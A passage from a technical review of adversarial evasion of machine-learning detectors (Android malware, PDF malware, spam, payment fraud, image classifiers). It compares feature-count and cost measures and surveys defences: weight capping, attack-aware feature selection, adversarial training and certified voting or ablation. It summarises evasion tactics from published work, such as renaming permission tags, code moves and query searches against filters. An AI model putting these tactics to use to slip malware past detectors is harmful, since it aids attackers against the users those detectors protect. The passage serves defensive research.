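This attack is still greedy, but it chooses blocks of code instead of features. It succeeded on every app that didn't crash the code-editing software, and took a few minutes per app on average.

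The feature count can greatly overstate the effort in such an attack. Suppose one block adds the feature the attacker wants and 30 others. She has made one automated edit, but the count is 31, so a limit of 20 changed features would rule the attack out. Pierazzi and colleagues likewise conclude that a cap on changes in feature space matters less for attacks on real files.

A count can also understate the effort, because a short list of changes may be hard to build into a real file. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things an attacker has to settle:

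- which edits she can make automatically
- what the file must still be able to do afterwards
- whether it would look normal to a person who inspects it
- whether the changes would survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of dead code

A defender could detect and remove the unused permissions that Grosse and colleagues' attack adds to an app's manifest. An attacker can add 20 such permissions with very little effort, but they may not help her evade detection.

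Still, feature-space counts set a limit on real attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if there is a feature-space attack that obeys the corresponding rules. The same reasoning applies to counts. Every real file that evades the detector has a feature vector that evades it, so if the rules allow everything a real attacker can do, no real attack can change fewer features than the minimum needed in feature space. One edit may change all of those features, however, so the minimum is not a lower limit on the number of edits.

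### Do feature-space attacks stand in for real ones?

If simplified attacks resemble real ones, training a detector on the simplified kind should help it to stop the real kind. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested this on four detectors of malicious PDF files. Their feature-space attack looks for the input $x'$ that minimizes

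$$f(x') + \lambda \sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2.$$

With yes/no features, this charges the same price $\lambda$ for every change.

The real attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF file. It opens each variant in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to check that it is still harmful, and it keeps altering the most promising ones. Tong and colleagues repeatedly added the results of one attack or the other to each detector's training data, then ran EvadeML on 100 new malicious files. The table shows the share of files on which EvadeML failed.

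| Detector | Features | Before | After feature-space attacks | After EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 yes/no, file structure | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 961 yes/no, file structure | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | 135 numerical, file content | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate-B | 135 yes/no, file content | 100% | 100% | not needed |

The feature-space attack was a poor substitute on the two structure-based detectors but an excellent one on PDFRate-R. We can learn little from PDFRate-B, because it already stopped every EvadeML attack. The detectors in the last column also had an advantage, because they were trained on the same attack that was later used to test them.

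For the structure-based detectors, part of the problem was that every feature change had the same cost. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if the attacker can't change it on its own without disabling the malware, such as the feature that records a script set to run when the file opens. Training detectors on the feature-space attack gave much better protection when the attack was barred from changing conserved features, which amounts to giving those changes infinite cost.

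Detectors trained this way also resisted a range of other real attacks, while those trained on EvadeML were fragile against them. A feature-space attack with good rules can therefore be a better guide to real attacks in general than any one real attack.

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on Android malware, using as detectors Drebin, MaMaDroid and a neural network with Drebin's features. The table gives some of their results, again as the share of 100 altered apps that each detector caught. The feature-space attack is the same kind Tong and colleagues used.

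| Detector | Real attack | Before | After feature-space attacks | After the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | hide suspicious calls and text | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Drebin | encrypt text | 80% | 78% | 92% |
| Drebin | rename permission tags | 42% | 53% | 88% |
| Neural network | encrypt text | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Neural network | rename permission tags | 61% | 50% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid | move code within the app | 0% | 0% | 96% |

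The differences between attacks are larger than those between detectors with the same features. Encrypting text may change few of the features Drebin uses, so the detectors had little to learn from either kind of training. Renaming the permission tags hides every permission the app requests, and Drebin weights permissions heavily. If an app requests 20 permissions, one search-and-replace can remove 20 features. Moving code changes many of MaMaDroid's call proportions at once, and an attack that adjusts one value at a time doesn't imitate this.

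Berger and colleagues conclude that feature-space attacks are a poor basis for defence, but their results also show that a real attack can be a poor substitute for another real attack. In one test, they renamed a random selection of permission tags. Drebin originally caught 47 per cent of these apps. Training it on encrypted text didn't change that figure, while training on the feature-space attack raised it to 59 per cent. What matters is whether the training attack changes the same features as the one that follows. (Small differences in the table may be chance, because a gap of two points is only two apps.)

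Neither experiment compares a feature count with money or working time. But they show that two attacks can make very different changes even when those changes are counted by similar rules, so a detector that does well when every feature counts equally may do badly against the edits that attackers find easy.

### Finding out which features to change

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights only has to make the changes. Other attackers must also find out which changes will work, which adds to their cost. Lowd and Meek's search, which needs only the filter's decisions, finds an attack with at most twice the minimum number of changed words. This guarantee assumes that every word costs the same to change. The search lowers the count by replacing two changes with one, but replacing two $1 changes with one $10 change raises the cost.

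The search is also slow because it may have to try many such replacements. With 20 changes left, there are 190 possible pairs to remove. If 1,000 other words are available, a full round of two-for-one replacements takes up to 190,000 test messages.

Nelson and colleagues' method needs far fewer tests for numerical features when the detected inputs form a convex set. In that case, if any attack of a given cost evades detection, so does one of the same cost that changes only one feature. To find out whether a cost of 5 is enough, the attacker tries changing each feature alone, in each direction, at a cost of 5. If one of these inputs evades detection, she tries a lower cost, and if none does, she tries a higher one. With $D$ features and $L$ rounds, she needs at most $2DL$ tests.

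With 100 features and a starting range of $1 to $1,000, the method needs at most seven rounds, or 1,400 tests, to get within 10 per cent of the minimum cost. It assumes that the attacker can submit any combination of values, which isn't always possible with real files or payments.

Some tests can also harm the attacker more than others. A spammer loses little when a filter blocks a message to his own test account, but a declined payment may lead a bank to block the card. In Nelson and colleagues' search, the attacker ends a round as soon as one input gets through, so at most seven of the 1,400 tests can succeed and the classifier detects the rest. In Lowd and Meek's search, each delivered message removes at least one change, so an attacker who starts with 300 changes can have at most 300 test messages delivered, even after sending thousands. Both methods are much less attractive when each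 detection harms the attacker.

Tests can also reveal the attacker's intentions. Nelson and colleagues note that these are easier to guess when her search begins with the message she really wants to send, but they set this problem aside to study the strongest possible attacker.

The cost of testing per attack depends on how often the attacker can reuse the results. If a spammer uses Lowd and Meek's best word list against naive Bayes for a million messages, the roughly 62,000 test messages used to build the list come to about 0.06 per spam message. A fraudster with one large payment can't spread the testing over many attacks. The attacks by Kireev and colleagues run the classifier thousands of times for each input, which is easy on a copy of the classifier but would be hard to hide from a bank.

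Some newer papers report much smaller numbers. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) uses large language models to choose changes to Drebin-style features, and reports success rates of up to 97 per cent with an average of three attempts per app. An attempt may change any number of features, so this average doesn't measure how many features were changed. But the number of attempts may matter more than the number of changed features to an attacker who has to test her apps on a live detector.

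Attackers may also skip the search. Berger and colleagues argue that most simple attackers can't see a detector's weights or training data, so the attacker in their study had only a list of the features the detector reads. This attacker renamed every permission tag without any ranking or testing, and 58 of the 100 altered apps got past the original Drebin. Some easily changed features are informative simply because malware writers haven't bothered to change them. Tong and colleagues give the example of whether a PDF file names an author. Such a feature can have a large weight and take almost no effort to change.

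These experiments show what attackers could do under the researchers' assumptions, but criminals may choose to do something else. A criminal who already has a method that works has little reason to look for one that changes fewer features.

### The case for a plain count

The main argument for counting features is that it needs no prices. Darknet prices change, and different attackers pay different amounts for the same thing. A tester who assigns prices may also build a wrong guess about the attacker into the result. Another researcher can also reproduce a count from the data alone.

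A count also limits the possible cost if the prices are roughly known. Suppose the minimum feature count is $k$, the cheapest permitted change costs $p_{\min}$ and the most expensive costs $p_{\max}$. If the prices add up, then

$$k\,p_{\min} \;\le\; \text{minimal adversarial cost} \;\le\; k\,p_{\max}.$$

The first inequality holds because every successful attack changes at least $k$ features. The second holds because some successful attack changes exactly $k$ features, and each of those features costs at most $p_{\max}$ to change.

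If a spammer needs one to three seconds to edit a word, a minimum count of ten means that the fastest attack takes 10 to 30 seconds. On the payment data, a minimum count of one means that the cheapest attack could cost anywhere from ten cents to $20. The count is therefore a good measure of attack cost when each change takes a similar amount of time or money, but not when the amounts differ by a factor of 200.

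The lower limit can be useful even when most prices are uncertain. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender doesn't need to know an attacker's exact costs, because a system that withstands an attacker with low costs will also withstand one with higher costs. But the limit fails if one purchase or edit changes several features at once, because the attacker then pays less than the sum of the separate prices.

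Counts are still comparable only between experiments with the same features, permitted changes and decision thresholds. Testers can make a count more informative by also publishing which features changed. Readers can then apply their own prices to each attack, although a search based on those prices might find a cheaper one. For the payment data, the list would at least show whether a count of one meant a ten-cent change of device or a $20 card.

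## What makes a classifier harder to flip with a few changes?

A classifier is harder to flip with a few changes when its decision depends on many features and no small group of them has most of the influence. Designers can encourage this by adjusting the weights, the choice of features or the training data. They can also split the input between many models that vote, which lets them prove that a certain number of changes can't flip the decision. Most of these methods somewhat reduce accuracy on unattacked inputs.

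### Spreading the weight

Write $|w_{(1)}| \ge |w_{(2)}| \ge \dots$ for a linear classifier's absolute weights in descending order. With yes/no features, $K$ changes can lower the score by at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_{(k)}|.$$

A classifier is harder to flip with a few changes when its features share the total weight more evenly. Shrinking every weight by the same factor doesn't help, because the scores shrink by that factor too.

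In the earlier six-feature example, the absolute weights ranged from 0.4 to 2.0 and summed to 6.6. Suppose each weight keeps its sign but has an absolute value of 1.1, so the sum is still 6.6.

| | Original weights | All weights 1.1 in size |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Score after each change | 1.3, −0.2 | 1.7, 0.6, −0.5 |
| Changes needed | 2 | 3 |
| Weight evenness | 0.67 | 1 |

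The last row is a measure of how equal the weights are, which Zhang and colleagues define for $d$ features as

$$E = \frac{2}{d-1}\left[\, d - \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{|w_{(1)}| + \dots + |w_{(k)}|}{|w_{(1)}| + \dots + |w_{(d)}|} \,\right].$$

Each fraction is the share of the total weight held by the $k$ heaviest features. With the original weights, the six shares are 0.30, 0.53, 0.71, 0.85, 0.94 and 1, which add up to 4.33. $E$ is therefore 0.4 × (6 − 4.33), or 0.67. $E$ is 1 when all the weights are equal in size and 0 when one feature has all the weight.

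Evenness can be computed without running any attacks, but a tester can't use it in place of the average minimum count. Zhang and colleagues compared the two measures on 200 linear spam filters, each trained on a different 200 emails, and found almost no correlation. They suggest this is because evenness doesn't account for the data. In the even-weighted example, moving the constant from −0.5 to −2.5 lowers the starting score to 0.8, and changing one feature is then enough to evade the classifier, although the evenness is still 1. The 200 filters may also have had similar weights, which would hide any effect of evenness.

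### An Android detector with capped weights

Demontis and colleagues limited how large any weight could become while training the Drebin malware detector. An ordinary support vector machine chooses its weights and constant to minimize

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 + C \sum_j \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_j f(x_j)\bigr),$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if app $j$ is malware and −1 if it is harmless. The first part discourages large weights, and the second penalizes apps that the detector misclassifies or only just gets right. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them. The Secure SVM minimizes the same quantity but requires every weight to stay between a lower and an upper cap.

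The data contained 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 features that best separated the two classes. They chose the caps by trying nine combinations and scoring each by its normal detection rate plus a hundredth of its average detection rate under attack. A gain of 50 percentage points under attack therefore counted the same as a gain of half a point in normal detection.

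Demontis and colleagues then attacked the detectors with full knowledge of the weights, holding false positives at 1 per cent. Detection by the ordinary support vector machine fell to 60 per cent after two feature changes, while the capped version took 15 changes to fall that far. That is 7.5 times as many, though they describe the improvement as about tenfold. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in the capped one. Two changes could therefore lower the ordinary detector's score by about 5 at most, and 15 changes could lower the capped detector's by about 7.5.

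Demontis and colleagues describe the drop in normal detection as slight. Without an attack, the best detector was a third one, which averaged 50 support vector machines, each trained on a random half of the features. It caught more than 96 per cent of the malware, and the ordinary and capped detectors caught slightly less. Averaging also evens out the weights, but less than capping does, and the largest weight was still about 1.

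Capping also changed which edits the attacker made. Against the ordinary detector, she most often added a call that reads text messages. That feature had 0.25 per cent of the total weight, 25 times what it would have had if all 10,000 weights were equal. Against the capped detector, she mostly removed features, because the chosen caps allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of harmlessness. Removing a call from a working app is usually harder than adding one, so 15 changes against the capped detector probably take more than 7.5 times the work of two against the ordinary one.

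The choice of weights can raise the number of changes an attacker needs only up to a limit. If the attacker can change any feature, they can make the malware's feature vector identical to that of a harmless app the detector accepts, and the detector must give identical vectors the same answer. The minimum number of changes is therefore at most the number of features in which the malware differs from the nearest accepted app.

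### Why sparse classifiers are easier to evade

Designers often prefer a sparse classifier, in which most weights are zero, because it is fast and easy to explain. Demontis and colleagues point out that this conflicts with security, since an attacker only has to change the few features that the classifier uses. Capping the weights makes the classifier rely on many features, including redundant ones, so an attacker has to change more of them.

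However, the conflict depends on how one measures the attack. Suppose each feature can move by 1 in the attacker's favour and the score must fall by slightly more than 1.95.

| | 100 weights of 0.1 | 4 weights of 1, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 10 | 4 |
| Smallest L-infinity change | 0.195 | 0.488 |
| Fewest changed features | 20 | 2 |

The sparse classifier withstands an L-infinity change 2.5 times as large, but changing a tenth as many features is enough to evade it. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses the first effect, comparing two ways of compressing an input into a smaller set of weighted sums, one of which sets many of the weights to zero. For a linear classifier that takes these sums as input, the sparse version provably keeps the decision unchanged within larger L-infinity and L2 distances. This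 result doesn't extend to the number of changed features, and by that measure the same sparsity can make evasion easier.

### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Many classifiers use only a selection of the available features, and the usual way to choose them is by accuracy. That tends to discard redundant features, so the resulting classifier may be just as accurate but take fewer changes to evade. Zhang and colleagues instead choose the set of features $\theta$ that maximizes

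$$G(\theta) + \lambda\, S(\theta),$$

where $G$ is the classifier's accuracy and $S$ is the average number of changes that a simulated attack needs. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the second part matters. The search can start with no features and repeat these steps:

1. Add each unused feature to the current set in turn, and train a classifier on each enlarged set.
2. Estimate its accuracy, attack it, and record the average size of the smallest changes found.
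3. Keep the feature that gives the highest combined score.
4. Stop when the set has reached the required size.

It can also start with every feature and drop one per round.

They tried the first version on a spam filter with 500 candidate words. They set $\lambda$ as high as they could without losing more than 1 per cent of normal detection. Without an attack, the new filters did about as well as filters chosen for accuracy alone. Under attack, they detected significantly more spam at every set size tested, whether or not the attacker knew the filter's weights. But a spammer who changed up to 20 words could still evade the filter almost every time, even with an imperfect copy to practise on.

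The results on malicious PDF files were less clear. Zhang and colleagues started with 114 keywords, dropped them one at a time, and let the attacker add up to 50 keywords to each file. The new detectors did better in most cases, but with a fully informed attacker only a few differences were statistically significant. The selection mostly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files than in legitimate ones. This makes sense because the attacker can only add keywords, so she can easily imitate a legitimate file that contains many copies of a keyword but not one that contains none.

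The method takes a lot of computation. Choosing 400 words out of 500 means evaluating about 120,000 sets of words, and each evaluation requires training a classifier and simulating attacks on it. With all 545,333 features in the Drebin data, the first round alone would involve more than half a million sets.

### Training on attacked inputs

Neural networks have no single list of weights to cap, so designers usually use adversarial training. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) describes a simple form that works with any type of classifier. The defender trains the classifier, runs the attack on every malicious example in the training data, adds the successful evasions to the data with the label "malicious", and trains again. This repeats until the attack finds no new evasions, which took 5 to 20 rounds in the paper's experiments.

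When training stops at that point, the training data contain every evasion that the attack can find against the final classifier. The classifier's total training error is therefore at least as large as its error under that attack, so a low training error guarantees a low error under attack. This guarantee covers only the training examples, and Li and colleagues note that it fails if real attackers find better evasions than the attack used in training.

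A greedy attack makes this problem easy to miss. Take the earlier classifier in which features 1 and 2 only work together:

$$f = 2.5 - x_3 - x_4 - x_5 - 3\,x_1 x_2.$$

The greedy attack changed three features, although adding only features 1 and 2 is enough to evade the classifier. Suppose that retraining on the attack's results halves the weights of features 3, 4 and 5. The attack now adds all three, reaches a score of 1.0 and finds no single change that lowers it further. A tester who relies on this attack would report that the input can no longer evade the classifier, but the minimum is still two changes. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by restarting their attack from many random inputs, some of which may already contain one feature of such a pair.

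The same kind of error can affect tests of image networks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* trained networks on CIFAR-100 with attacks that changed up to 60 pixels, then tested them with ten changed pixels. The table gives their accuracy without an attack, under a gradient attack called SAIF, under a random search that uses no gradients, and under several attacks combined.

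| Training method | No attack | SAIF | Random search | Combined attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 67.0% | 60.9% | 41.6% | 41.6% | 4 h 27 min |
| A variant called sTRADES | 70.9% | 65.2% | 50.3% | 50.2% | 5 h 10 min |
| Faster method with loss smoothing | 65.3% | 60.4% | 54.3% | 52.2% | 1 h 5 min |

SAIF alone lowers the first network's accuracy by only about 6 percentage points with ten changed pixels, while the combined attacks lower it by about 25. SAIF also ranks the last method third, though it is the strongest of the three. The random search did much more damage to the first network than any of the gradient attacks, so the training may have made the gradient misleading without removing all the small changes that fool the network.

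Training against few-pixel attacks helps, as the 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10 showed. But accuracy measured under a particular attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, just as the number of features a greedy attack changes is an upper limit on the minimum needed.

### Certificates from voting

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can flip the decision on a given input. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the minimum number of features that must change to flip the decision, and a certificate gives a lower limit. For a linear classifier with yes/no features, the sorted weights are enough to provide a certificate.

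For other classifiers, designers can build the guarantee into the structure. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the features into non-overlapping groups, train one model on each, and have the models vote. Each feature belongs to only one group, so changing it can affect only one model's vote.

Suppose that 101 models vote 80 to 21 for "malware". Each vote that the attacker turns narrows the gap of 59 by two. After 29 changes the vote is at worst 51 to 50, and the decision stands. In general, the number of changes that the decision is certain to withstand is

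$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, one has to subtract 1 from the gap first.) The proof makes no assumption about how the models work or how far a feature moves. It also holds if the attacker tampered with the same features in the training data.

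The certificate depends on the models agreeing, and each model receives only a small part of the input. For their best certificates on CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd used 115 networks, so each received about nine of the 1,024 pixels. Giving each network pixels spread evenly over the image worked much better than choosing them at random. But any split still loses some information, because no network can use a pattern that depends on pixels from two different groups.

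When there are more than two classes, votes for classes outside the top two are also wasted. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore add a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the top two it scores higher. This raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. These medians cover all the test images, with misclassified images ranked below zero, so at least half of the images are correctly classified and guaranteed to withstand that many changes.

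Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, use the same idea for decision trees. To defend against $b$ changed features, they divide the features into $2b+1$ groups and train a tree on each. Changing $b$ features then affects at most $b$ trees, which is always a minority. With $b = 3$, at least four of the seven trees are unaffected. However, unaffected trees can still be wrong. If two of the seven are wrong before the attack, the vote is 5 to 2, and the prediction is certified against one changed feature instead of three.

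To improve accuracy, Calzavara and colleagues repeat the process with new random groups and combine all the trees. One feature can then affect a tree in every repetition, so the simple vote count is no longer enough. Instead, they look for the $b$ features that together appear in the most trees, counting only the features each tree tests on the way to its current answer. They assume that changing any of these features makes the tree wrong. Real attacks do less damage than they assume, so the result is a cautious estimate of accuracy under attack.

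If an attacker can change any $b$ features, an accurate classifier needs more than $b$ informative features, whatever learning method is used. Otherwise the attacker can change every feature that separates the two classes.

### Certificates from hidden pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, run a single network on many incomplete copies of the image. Each copy keeps $k$ randomly chosen pixels and replaces the rest with a special code that differs from every colour, including black. The final answer is the class that the network outputs most often. An attacker who changes a few pixels can influence only the copies that keep at least one of those pixels.

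For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and 45 kept, the chance that a copy misses one changed pixel is 739/784, or about 94 per cent. The chance that it misses eight is

$$\frac{739}{784} \times \frac{738}{783} \times \dots \times \frac{732}{777} \approx 0.62.$$

So about 38 per cent of the copies include a changed pixel. In general, if the image has $d$ pixels and the attacker changes $\rho$ of them, this share is

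$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

In the worst case, the network changes its answer on every one of those copies. If it gave the right digit on a share $p$ of the copies before the attack, it still gives the right digit on at least $p - \Delta$ afterwards. The decision can't flip if $p - \Delta$ is more than half, which for eight changed pixels means $p$ must be above about 0.88. Levine and Feizi estimate $p$ from 10,000 random copies, so each certificate holds with 95 per cent confidence.

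The number of kept pixels has to be a compromise, because keeping too few often makes the network get the digit wrong, and keeping too many usually includes the changed ones.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy without an attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none |
| 25 | 93.1% | 5 pixels |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |

Levine and Feizi also attacked the version that keeps 45 pixels. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence in their comparison. For a network trained against L-infinity attacks, the median was only 4, so training against a different kind of change can make few-pixel attacks easier.

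The true median for the 45-pixel version is therefore between 9 and 31. Part of this gap comes from the method of proof. With 45 pixels kept and 12 changed, more than half of the copies include a changed pixel, so this certificate can't go above 11, even for an image that the network classifies correctly on every copy.

The method is also slow. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a later version with a tighter proof classifies up to 100,000 copies of each image and takes 5.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Their own method runs each of its 115 small networks once, which takes about 7 milliseconds.

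### Certificates for an existing network

Voting and hidden pixels both require a specially built classifier. A verifier instead tries to prove that an existing network's decision is safe, by calculating bounds on its outputs over all the changes the attacker may make. The fastest verifiers pass linear bounds from layer to layer. This method works on convex sets, but the changes allowed by a feature budget don't form a convex set. For example, suppose the attacker may brighten either of two pixels by up to 1, but not both. The changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are allowed, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is not.

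Simply letting both pixels change by up to 1 would include attacks far stronger than the budget permits. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, instead work out the smallest convex set that contains all the permitted changes. In the example, this is the triangle in which the two changes add up to no more than 1. Within it, the most that a linear score can fall is still the larger of the two gains, so the first layer loses no precision. Calculating limits over this set made the leading few-pixel verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

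### How certified counts compare with attacks

The table compares the best median certificates from these experiments with what attacks achieve on ordinary networks. The ImageNet certificate is from Levine and Feizi, who kept 1,000 of about 50,000 pixels, and the other two are from Hammoudeh and Lowd.

| Images | Median certificate | Certified classifier's accuracy, no attack | Attacks on ordinary networks |
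|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12 pixels | 87.2% | a median of 9 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 62.4% | 5 pixels leave 6.0% accuracy, 10 leave 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 16 pixels | 61.0% | 20 pixels leave 17.2% accuracy, 50 leave 3.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the certified classifier is guaranteed to classify at least half of the images correctly with 13 changed pixels. The ordinary network in Levine and Feizi's comparison was 93 per cent accurate without an attack, and the certified classifier loses about 30 percentage points of that accuracy to get its guarantee. That is a large loss if attacks are rare. A designer can recover some of the accuracy by accepting a smaller certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd's classifier was 75.0 per cent accurate with a median certificate of ten pixels.

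Certificates are smaller for data in tables, where there are fewer features to divide. Hammoudeh and Lowd predicted temperatures from 128 features and house prices from 352, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 3°C of the true temperature or 15 per cent of the true price. The median certificate was four features for temperatures and three for house prices, compared with one for randomized ablation on both data sets.

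All these certificates are measured in changed features, so a single edit that inserts a block of code and adds 31 features could exceed their limits. Voting can avoid this because its proof depends only on how many models the attacker's changes affect. If a designer can put all the features that one edit changes into the same group, that edit changes at most one vote, and the certificate can be measured in edits.
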